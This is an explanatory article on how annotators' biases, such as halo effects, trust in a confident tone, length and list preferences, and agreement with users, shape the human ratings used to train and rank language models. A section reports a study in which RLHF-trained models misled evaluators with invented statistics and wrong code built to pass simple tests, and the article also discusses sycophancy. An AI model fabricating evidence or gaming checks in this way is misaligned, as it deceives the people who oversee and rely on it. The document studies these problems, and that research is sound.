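# Cognitive bias and emotional strain in people who rate machine-generated text

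## What do annotators rate, and what are the ratings used for?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to produce text by predicting the next word in enormous collections of human writing. After this stage, a model imitates both the good and the bad writing it has read, so its developers pay people, called annotators, to judge its answers. Annotators mostly supply preference judgements, which are judgements of which text is better, or how good a text is, where no answer key exists. Developers use these judgements to train models and to rank them.

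Annotators, like everyone else, have cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from a known right answer or from what they would conclude on careful reflection. A model trained on their verdicts can learn these biases. The work can also be tiring, and it can distress annotators who check models for harmful output. How much either problem affects a model depends on how the verdicts are used.

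### One judgement from start to finish

In *Lecture 8* of a course on training with human feedback, Lambert gives the example of asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, then asks which poem is better. The answer can't be checked the way a sum can be checked with a calculator.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons built at the chipmaker NVIDIA. Suppose annotators rate the two poems under its rules. Three to five people judge each pair independently. Each picks a number from −3 (response 1 is much better) to +3 (response 2 is much better), excluding zero, or marks both responses as invalid, and then writes a sentence or two of justification. They may search the web but may not consult a language model. Say four annotators answer −2, −1, −1 and +2. Only the three scores closest to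 one another count, so the +2 is dropped. The rest average −1.33, which rounds to −1. The dataset therefore records response 1 as slightly better, and that score doesn't reflect the fourth annotator's preference for response 2.

For training, developers usually reduce the label further to a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert points out that "chosen" means only that the response was better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

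The pair then helps to train a reward model, a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single numerical score. Training adjusts the reward model until chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones. After enough pairs, it can score any response, including ones no person has read. In the last stage, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides it into four steps: annotators rank outputs, developers combine the rankings, fit a reward model to them, and tune the chatbot against it. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot on the comparisons.

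Leaderboards use the same kind of verdict to rank models. On the public website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, the visitor votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad", and sees the models' names only afterwards. Arena turns the votes into a score for each model. On 23 November 2026, 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly digest of the rankings, listed two Google models at the top, with 1527 and 1520 points. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), which scores models in the same way, a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes when the answers do not differ in style. A lead of 7 points therefore means winning about 51%, so a slight bias in how people vote could decide which model comes first.

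### Formats, and the people who fill them in

In pairwise comparison, the most common format for training, annotators choose between two responses. Some versions allow ties, and others, like Wang and colleagues', force a choice. With a rating scale, annotators score one text on its own. Annotators for *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, scored each response from 0 to 4 for qualities such as helpfulness. The thumbs-up button in a chat window is a rating scale with two points. Professional work often calls for a rubric, a list of criteria that each add or subtract points.

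In error marking, annotators highlight the faulty words in a text or label each step of a solution. Lambert gives the usual labels for reasoning steps as −1 for incorrect, 0 for neutral and 1 for correct. In harm labelling, annotators often answer yes or no to whether a response is harmful. Coyne notes that developers can store the majority's answer or the percentage who said yes. The majority's answer is the same whether 51% or 99% of annotators find the response harmful.

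The rating format can matter a great deal. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers judged machine-written legal work on 30 tasks, with three versions of each piece deliberately made to differ in quality. Rankings built from pairwise comparisons correlated with the intended order at 0.91, and rankings from rubric scores at 0.15. The comparisons also took less than half as long as rubric scoring. The study covered one profession and one way of creating quality differences, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other areas, such as medical advice.

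The annotators for early public datasets, from 2022 and 2023, were crowdworkers (people who take small paid tasks online) or volunteers, and there were few quality checks. Outsourced and specialist teams now do much of the work. Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, through the contractors Scale AI and Translated. They required a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for programming. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and rate and critique a set of replies, partly to make the chatbot less flattering.

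Lawyers, bankers, programmers and journalists are at the top of the market. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports top rates of 150 dollars an hour or more, and lists brokers that supply these workers to AI companies, including Surge, Outlier and Mercor. Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than 4 million dollars a day, or roughly 130 dollars each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Not all of them rate text, since much of the work is writing difficult prompts. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as six weeks of weekly batches, with more of the early batches discarded while the buyer and annotators work out what the instructions mean.

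### From verdicts to scores

Both reward models and leaderboards need a rule that connects scores nobody can see to choices that people make. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-b(r_A - r_B))}$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator picks A over B. The scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ stand for the quality of the two responses, exp is the exponential function, and $b$ sets how reliably people pick the response with the higher score. If the first goldfish poem has a score of 3.2 and the second 1.0, the gap is 2.2. With $b = 1$, exp(−2.2) is about 0.11, and the probability of picking the first poem is 1/1.11, or 90%. Halving $b$ lowers it to 75%. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this pair of figures to simulate noisier annotators. At $b = 0$, the probability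 is 50% regardless of the scores.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable. The formula depends only on the product of $b$ and the gap between scores, so it is impossible to tell from the choices alone whether careful annotators compared similar texts or careless ones compared very different texts. Developers normally fix $b$ at one value for everybody, so any differences in care affect the fitted scores instead.

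Researchers call $b$ the "rationality" parameter, but the name overstates what it captures. It does reflect that people make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, as *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) notes. But for any positive $b$, the better response wins more than half the time, so errors can move a vote towards 50–50 but never past it. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, arguing that a fixed value amounts to assuming that all human error is evenly spread noise.

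Their example is a famous psychology puzzle. Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and joined anti-nuclear protests. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Most people choose the second, which cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 80 of 100 annotators make that choice, the Bradley-Terry fit with $b = 1$ scores the wrong answer 1.4 points higher. Any other positive $b$ changes the size of the gap, but the wrong answer still scores higher.

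Inattention causes a subtler problem. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), if annotators are equally inattentive in every comparison, the scores shrink, as they would with a lower $b$. If their attention varies between comparisons, there may be no single set of scores that fits their choices.

Real votes depart from the formula, though not always in ways that change a ranking. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, checked the formula against 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as predicted. They attribute this to people judging near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for it barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

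### What a split vote can mean

If 60 of 100 annotators choose the first of two poems, the stored labels are the same whichever of three explanations is true. The annotators may all slightly prefer the first poem, but 40 chose the second by mistake, which is random error. They may all prefer the second on reflection, but a shared habit led 60 to choose the first, which is systematic error. Or 60 may like one sort of poem and 40 another, in which case nobody has made a mistake.

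Averaging more verdicts reduces only random error. Suppose every annotator would, after careful thought, rate poem A one point above poem B, but each verdict misses that difference by about 2 points in either direction. The average of $n$ verdicts then misses by about $2/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1 point for 4 annotators, 0.2 for 100 and 0.02 for 10,000. Yang and colleagues saw this effect with lawyers, whose single comparisons favoured the intended better version only about 67% of the time but whose pooled rankings were nearly right.

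If all the annotators also share a bias worth 1.5 points in B's favour, the average rating approaches 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 as their number grows. Four annotators would give an unclear result, while 10,000 would give an average very close to −0.5, so paying for more annotators would only increase confidence in the wrong winner.

If there are again no biases or slips, and 60% of people truly prefer A by 3 points while 40% truly prefer B by 2, the average preference for A is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1 point. The careful annotators who all agreed had the same average, but here no one holds the average view.

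A bias that only one annotator has is less dangerous than one that many share. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of emotionally expressive machine text, three annotators gave average ratings of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Pairwise comparison largely removes this kind of strictness or generosity, since it applies to both responses, but it does not remove a preference for longer answers or for whichever comes first.

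Differences of taste are common enough that treating them as mistakes would be a mistake. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, offering responses written to reflect different values. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might want an answer that draws on faith, or a secular one. Every country had substantial groups on each side of the divides that the survey measured. (This takes for granted that annotators hold the preferences they report, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions.)

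Pairwise votes can hide such groups. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) constructs two imaginary populations ranking six models. In one, 60% of people rank them from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the other, tastes are thoroughly mixed. Every head-to-head vote comes out the same in both populations, so Bradley-Terry gives both the same leaderboard, with a, b and c on top. Those three include everyone's favourite in the mixed population but are the three worst choices for 40% of people in the divided one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that researchers cannot recover the underlying mix of preferences from pairwise choices alone and need rankings of at least three responses.

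### What agreement measures

Dataset builders usually defend their labels by showing that annotators agree. Raw agreement flatters them when one label is rare, so they correct for chance, most often with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, at their own usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In *BAIT* (2026), two annotators checked 50 news articles for appeals to what everyone else thinks, and agreed on 45 of them. But one found such appeals in only three articles and the other in only four, so chance alone would have produced 87% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.87)/(1 − 0.87), or 0.23.

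A high kappa deserves some suspicion too. Wang and colleagues report 0.89, using a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and they credit strict recruitment and quality control as well as filtering. The filtering must account for part of it, because they calculated kappa after discarding outlying verdicts and the pairs that annotators disagreed on most. In the older *HelpSteer2*, kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after similar filtering. Such filtering removes some careless ratings, but it may also remove ratings that reflect minority tastes.

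Measuring agreement cannot reveal a bias that annotators share. If two annotators always choose the longer response, and the longer response is better in 60 of 100 pairs, they agree on every pair and kappa is 1, but they are wrong 40 times. Adding more annotators with the same habit would not reveal the problem. Yang and colleagues warn that, with both rubrics and comparisons, annotators may converge on surface cues that have little to do with quality.

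Comparing annotators with a trusted reference can reveal a shared bias, unless the people who wrote the reference share it too. For *Play Favorites* (2025), a more experienced team labelled 210 items separately, and the regular annotators matched its labels 91% of the time on average. Coyne adds that agreement is the wrong test when annotators are supposed to represent a varied public, because a faithful sample should disagree.

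### Where human ratings still matter

Developers no longer depend on human judgments for everything. In mathematics and programming, software can check an answer against a known solution or run the code, and training can reward whatever passes. *RubricHub* (2026) notes that this works only when a task has a clear right answer. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rewards built from rubrics, where an LLM judge (a language model doing the annotator's job) marks a response against each criterion. LLM judges can also compare pairs of responses directly. Lambert writes that many new teams use such substitutes instead of human data, and that nobody outside the leading companies knows the balance of human and machine feedback used in their latest models.

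People remain most useful where quality is hard to write down as a test. Wang and colleagues give the example of judging whether a story is engaging, including its pace and plot. AI companies' continued use of human workers supports this. In 2025 Wang and colleagues observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists despite having the strongest models, and in September 2026 Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review to improve its models.

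Human ratings are also used to evaluate the LLM judges that replace human annotators. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) had LLM judges rank models by comparing each with a fixed opponent, then compared the results with Arena's human ranking. The correlation, where 1 would mean the same order, ranged from 0.43 to 0.54 across a dozen different opponents. *Play Favorites* used human scores as the reference for measuring how much LLM judges favour their own output. Neither comparison can show whether a disagreement comes from the judge's error or the annotators', and an LLM judge that shared the annotators' biases would appear more accurate than one without them.

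## Which features of a text sway annotators apart from its quality?

Annotators rely on whether an answer sounds confident, is long or takes the user's side because they can see these features at once, while checking whether the answer is true can take several minutes. When many annotators rely on the same feature, their ratings contain a systematic error.

Features such as length and a confident tone are hard to study because they often come with real quality. Experts tend to sound sure of themselves, and thorough answers tend to be long. A link between length and high ratings is evidence of bias only if researchers can judge the answers' quality some other way, or can change the length and keep everything else the same.

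### First impressions

The halo effect occurs when an overall impression influences judgments of separate qualities, as when a teacher who dislikes a pupil's handwriting marks the arithmetic more harshly. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found signs of it in ratings of machine-written text. In the first of their two experiments, crowdworkers judged 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group answered yes-or-no questions about ten kinds of error, such as whether a response repeated itself or stated something false. Using separate groups kept the error checks from influencing the overall scores.

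The researchers also included "distractors", responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. For example, the prompt might ask how to descale a kettle and the response might explain how to prune roses. The response is useless as an answer, but its statements about roses are as likely to be true as anything else the model writes, and the instructions told annotators to judge facts "regardless of what the request said". Annotators rightly marked distractors down for relevance but not for repetition or refusal. However, they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators quickly decided a response was bad and then expected to find errors in it.

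Some of this effect may come from annotators misreading the question. A description of the wrong product looks a lot like a false description of the right one, so an annotator could mark a factual error without any halo effect. Misreading is a harder way to explain the extra self-contradictions they marked, because whether a text contradicts itself doesn't depend on the prompt. Carelessness is an unlikely cause, because annotators scored the distractor below its partner more than 97% of the time.

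In the same experiment, refusing a reasonable request lowered overall scores the most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered them much less. People may care little about accuracy, or they may not have noticed the errors. The group marking errors had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the group giving overall scores did not.

A halo can also make ratings look more trustworthy than they are. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 choices that at least 736 clinicians made between unlabelled medical answers from 13 models, including GPT-5. In 5,168 of these comparisons, the clinician also rated both answers for accuracy and harmlessness. The preferred answer had the lower accuracy rating in only 2.1% of cases and the lower harmlessness rating in 4.0%. But clinicians may have rated an answer generously because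 they had already picked it. Collecting the choices and the ratings from different clinicians would rule this out.

The two accuracy ratings tied in about another 37% of the comparisons. Elhassan and colleagues correctly count these as votes that carry no information about accuracy, but this is a little unfair to the clinicians, who have to choose on something else if both answers are accurate.

### Confident tone

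People judge how clever and trustworthy speakers are partly from how they speak. Linguists call the beliefs behind these judgements language ideology and have mostly studied them through accents. For example, Hosking and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners found non-native speakers less credible. Annotators may similarly find a written answer more credible when it states everything as fact.

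Their second experiment tested this on 1,500 responses from five models. For four sets of responses, the researchers added an instruction before the prompt, which they hid from annotators. The instructions told the model to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to be cautious and uncertain, to use simple language, or to use complex language. A fifth set had no added instruction. As before, one group gave overall scores and another marked errors, while a third rated how assertive and how complex each response was. Hosking and colleagues then checked 300 examples for each error type themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

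The table shows the percentage of responses, excluding refusals, in which crowdworkers and researchers each found a factual error. The last column is the crowdworkers' percentage divided by the researchers'.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
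| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The researchers found factual errors in assertive responses about twice as often as in cautious ones. Crowdworkers reported errors in the assertive responses less than a third as often. Similarly, crowdworkers reported statements that misrepresented the request in 2.6% of assertive responses, while the researchers reported them in 19.3%.

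The researchers served as their own experts, which is an obvious weakness. They knew what they were testing and could often have guessed the hidden instruction from the tone. If that made them check confident text more suspiciously, it would have widened the gap. But it can't explain why the crowdworkers' own rate fell from 7.1% to 2.2% as the text became more assertive. That fall would be justified only if the assertive responses were much more accurate than the cautious ones. There is reason to expect the opposite, because cautious responses tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong.

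The numbers are also small. The researchers' percentages correspond to 14 errors in 57 assertive responses and 6 in 48 cautious ones, a gap that could arise by chance. The results may also overstate how often annotators miss errors in general. In the first experiment, four people annotated each response and the most common answer counted, so an error that only one of them noticed was left out of the results. If the second experiment used the same method, individual annotators caught more errors under every instruction than the table suggests.

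Leaving out refusals creates another difference between the groups. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so the remaining cautious responses may be responses to easier prompts.

The study's best-known figure, a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality, is weaker evidence than the table. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that good answers may come across as more assertive. The form also called assertiveness "persuasiveness" and asked how "assertive and persuasive" a response was. A correct, well-argued answer is persuasive, so some of the correlation probably comes from measuring quality twice. Annotators seem to penalise doubt more than they reward confidence. When the hidden instructions changed the tone directly, the assertive version scored only slightly higher than the version without instructions, and the cautious version scored worst.

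These findings all concern models from 2023 or earlier, including Llama 2 13B. Their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but there's no obvious reason why readers would have stopped trusting a confident tone.

### Complex language

Long words and technical terms might have the same effect, by suggesting that the writer is an expert. Overall quality correlated with complexity, at 0.53, but Hosking and colleagues found no sign that complex wording hid factual errors. Crowdworkers reported errors at nearly the same rate in simple and complex text, while the researchers found fewer in the complex text, so crowdworkers missed more errors in the simple text. However, crowdworkers seemed to miss repetition in complex text. They found it in 3.2% of the complex responses, while the researchers found it in 15.2%.

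Annotators also rated simple text as less assertive, which makes the effects of tone and complexity hard to separate. If complexity explained the apparent effect of confidence, crowdworkers should have caught most of the errors in simple text, as they did in cautious text. In simple text they caught about a fifth as many errors as the researchers did, similar to the result with no instruction. A cleaner test would compare four versions of every answer, combining a confident or cautious tone with simple or complex language.

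Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closer to isolating single features. To study jargon, they had a language model rewrite an answer with more technical terms, then rewrite the result in plainer language. People compared the two rewritten versions, which should cancel most of the other small changes that any rewriting makes. The researchers did the same for length, list formatting, flattery and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each feature and three people judging each pair.

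The researchers also counted choices in 2,500 examples from a large public training set, which they treat as human-labeled. When only one response contained jargon, that response was preferred 54.4% of the time. The link between jargon and people's choices was weaker in the rewritten pairs, so the small advantage in the training set may come from other qualities of responses that use jargon.

### Length

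Longer answers look as if more work or knowledge went into them, and in many datasets they win more often. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until responses began to repeat themselves. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual responses of up to 300 words, both people and LLM judges slightly favoured the longer response, and people did so a little more than the LLMs. The preference grew with the difference in length up to 100 words, then weakened. But length alone predicts little. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined HH-RLHF, a 2022 dataset from Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. Chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and the two could not be reliably distinguished by length.

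Clinicians also preferred longer answers. Elhassan and colleagues compared how well different features predicted a clinician's choice, on a scale from 0 (no better than guessing) to nearly 1. Accuracy and harmlessness ratings together scored 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness, which the study calls "surface" features, scored 0.588. The second score reflects more than length, because clarity and completeness are real virtues in a medical answer. The same clinicians also rated those two qualities, so a halo effect may have influenced these ratings too. The two groups of features overlap heavily, since using all the features together gave only 0.731.

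Longer answers failed on accuracy in 49.6% of ratings, compared with 24.1% for shorter ones. Difficult cases may call for longer answers and also produce more mistakes, so this difference doesn't show that length misleads clinicians.

The main objection to findings that annotators favour longer answers is that longer answers often contain more information. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often prefer detailed responses and sometimes ask for them. It leaves open whether human preferences are, or should be, independent of length.

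Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, turned the reply into a formula. They split the quality $Q$ of a response $z$ to an instruction $x$ into two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

$D$ is desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length. $H$ is the amount of information in the response, estimated from its conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the text a reader could not have predicted from the question. Longer responses usually have a higher $H$, but repeating a paragraph adds nothing to it. With GPT-4 as the judge, an answer pasted three times lost to the original more often than it won. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. These results fit the idea that information matters more than length, at least for GPT-4.

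An experiment can separate the effects of length and information by varying them independently. Researchers could start with a short answer containing two facts and write three new versions: one padded to twice the length with no added facts, one of the original length with four facts, and one twice as long with four facts. If annotators prefer the padded version to the original, they are responding to length itself, and if they prefer the four-fact version of the original length, they are responding to information.

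The rewritten pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues approximate the first of these comparisons, and they give little support to the idea that people like padding. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred by people averaged −0.12. List formatting had a positive correlation, so the other four features must average below −0.15. But the rewriting sometimes changed more than the intended feature. In the example they print, the short version says that exercise "reduces stress", while the long one is wordier and also mentions jogging, a target of 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol. An annotator could like the extra detail and dislike the stiff prose, and a single choice can't distinguish the two reactions.

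### Adjusting a leaderboard for style

A leaderboard could try to correct for such preferences after the votes are in. The operators of Chatbot Arena published a method for this in 2024. The basic idea is to add a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(r_A - r_B) - \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)\right)}$$

Here $s$ is a measurable feature such as length, and $\gamma$ is how strongly that feature sways votes. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.2 for every 100 words. If two answers have equal scores and A is 200 words longer, A should win about 60% of the time, since 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)) is 0.60. The adjusted leaderboard ranks models by $r$ alone, so A's model gets no credit for those extra wins.

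Adjusting for length works well if people like length for its own sake, but it unfairly lowers a model's score if they like the information that comes with it. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for three kinds of answer and had people compare each with a fixed opponent from the AlpacaEval leaderboard, then with an opponent of similar length. The last column gives AlpacaEval's own length-adjusted score, with GPT-4 as the judge. All figures are percentages of comparisons won.

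| Kind of answer | People, usual opponent | People, opponent of similar length | Length-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 29.6 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 56.0 | 54.1 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 58.9 | 49.4 |

Hu and colleagues compare the last column with the first and conclude that the adjustment is unreliable, because it misses people's verdict on concise answers by 24 points. That comparison seems unfair, because the adjustment is meant to estimate what would happen if both answers were equally long. The second column is a better standard for that, and the largest error against it is under 10 points. This error is in the direction critics of length adjustment would predict. People preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers 59% of the time, but the adjusted score for them is just below 50%.

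Matching lengths also doesn't show whether annotators favor length itself or the information that longer answers contain. Two answers of similar length usually contain similar amounts of information, so the concise answers' improvement from 10.8% to 29.6% could come from removing either advantage.

Elhassan and colleagues adjusted their medical ranking differently, by reversing a clinician's vote whenever the clinician had preferred one answer but rated the other as more accurate or less harmful. This materially changed the order of the models. The method avoids having to decide how much length should count, but it depends on the accuracy ratings being free of halo effects.

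### Formatting

Bullet points and numbered lists help readers find the main points quickly, but they can also make an answer look better organised than it is. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one of two responses used a list, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time.

Unlike the advantage of jargon, the advantage of lists grew when the researchers isolated it. The link between lists and people's choices was substantially stronger in the rewritten pairs, where both versions made much the same points, than in the training data. People favoured the lists about as often as reward models did.

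The researchers suggest that the difference stood out more when everything else was equal. Their instructions to pay close attention to the "content and formatting" of the responses may also have contributed. The questions were single sentences from Chatbot Arena, such as a request for the health benefits of exercise, and a list is often a sensible way to answer these. We can't tell from this result whether people would still choose a list for an argument that needs connected prose, where a preference for lists would do the most damage.

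### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful. It could appeal to annotators because people enjoy having their opinions confirmed, or because an annotator who shares the user's mistaken belief thinks the response is accurate.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, including which response was more truthful, more polite and closer to the user's stated beliefs. They then fitted a model that predicts people's choices from the features:

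$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)}$$

Each $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if response B does, and 0 if neither does. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly people's choices follow that feature.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response annotators preferred, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped a response to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56% (a weight of about 0.24), but a response with three advantages of that size would win about 67% of the time.

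The same researchers then tested whether people can resist a well-made falsehood. They collected 266 misconceptions, from "vaccines are dangerous" to subtle mistakes about mathematics. For each, a model wrote one paragraph correcting the belief, and another that defended it as persuasively as possible, selected from 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers compared each pair without looking anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for the misconceptions that were harder to recognise as false. (A widely quoted figure from this part of the paper, that the sycophantic answer won 95% of the time, describes a reward model comparing it with a bare one-line denial.)

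The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the answers that the paper calls sycophantic agreed with them only if they happened to hold the same beliefs. The test is therefore better evidence of how well people without expert knowledge can spot a persuasive error than of whether they enjoy agreement.

Later work has found a weaker preference for agreement. Bharadwaj and colleagues had people and LLM judges compare rewritten pairs of responses. People chose the more flattering version about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, while LLM judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Again, the annotators were reading flattery meant for someone else.

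Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, revisited the question with three human datasets. They argue that agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, so they had a language model judge both how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The model's judgments matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of test items. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

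| Dataset | All claims | Correct factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, the two responses were equally agreeable. In the rest, annotators chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment, the dataset from Zhang and colleagues' five-country study. Much of this preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement.

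The exception is Chatbot Arena's large +23.4 for invalid moral and interpersonal claims. This may be because visitors there type their own questions, so a response can side with them in their own quarrel, whereas HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were only asked to choose as if they had written the request. But the datasets also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the responses, so comparing them can't show whether this is the reason. Showing the same pair of responses to the person who made the claim and to a stranger would test it directly.

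### Wrong answers that convince

Annotators often judge under time pressure, and the text may come from a model that training has already made more persuasive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge text under these conditions. They compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known right answers, with 250 questions for each task.

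The reading task had 35 annotators recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They saw a long passage and a question with two possible answers. A model had picked one answer and argued for it, and the annotators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Both tasks paid more for correct decisions.

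A false positive here is a wrong answer that a person accepts. The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model built from human judgements of similar arguments and once with one built from Chatbot Arena votes.

| Task and training | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
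| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved the output of models trained with RLHF more often, by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, although it was hardly more likely to be correct. In every version of the experiment, at least 71% of annotators made more mistakes after RLHF, so a few gullible participants can't explain the result. The annotators were also still trying. In the reading task they used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests.

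RLHF changed how the models were wrong. Before it, the reading model sometimes switched partway through from defending one answer to defending the other, which was easy to spot. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more believable. In one case it made up economic statistics to support a wrong answer, and an annotator cited them as the reason for agreeing. Wrong programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the few simple tests that annotators wrote.

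A limitation of the programming result is that its reward simulated a hurried annotator and used no human judgements, because the researchers had too few to train on. They had seen that people tended to check code with a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward's correlation with people's actual verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63).

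Passages in the reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or very roughly 3,700 words. Reading one in full within the three-minute limit would take about 1,200 words a minute, several times a normal pace. Annotators mostly had to rely on the model's argument and what they could find by skimming. Even before RLHF, they were wrong more than 40% of the time when choosing between two answers.

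Wen and colleagues had no group that judged the same output without a time limit, so they can't say how many of the mistakes came from haste. They also rewarded some models for correctness itself, and those models misled people far less often when their output was wrong. All the models were small ones from 2023, with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the exact rates shouldn't be applied to current systems.

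## How much do ratings change with order, wording and layout?

Survey researchers have found since the 1960s that people often form an opinion only when someone asks for one. Such an opinion can depend on the wording of the question, what else is on the screen and what came just before. If annotators work this way, their ratings can change even when the text stays the same.

### Opinions made on the spot

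In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the first answer barely helped predict the second, as if many people had answered at random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, review this research and argue that annotators often behave the same way. Researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who has no opinion. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change dramatically when people can choose "I don't know".

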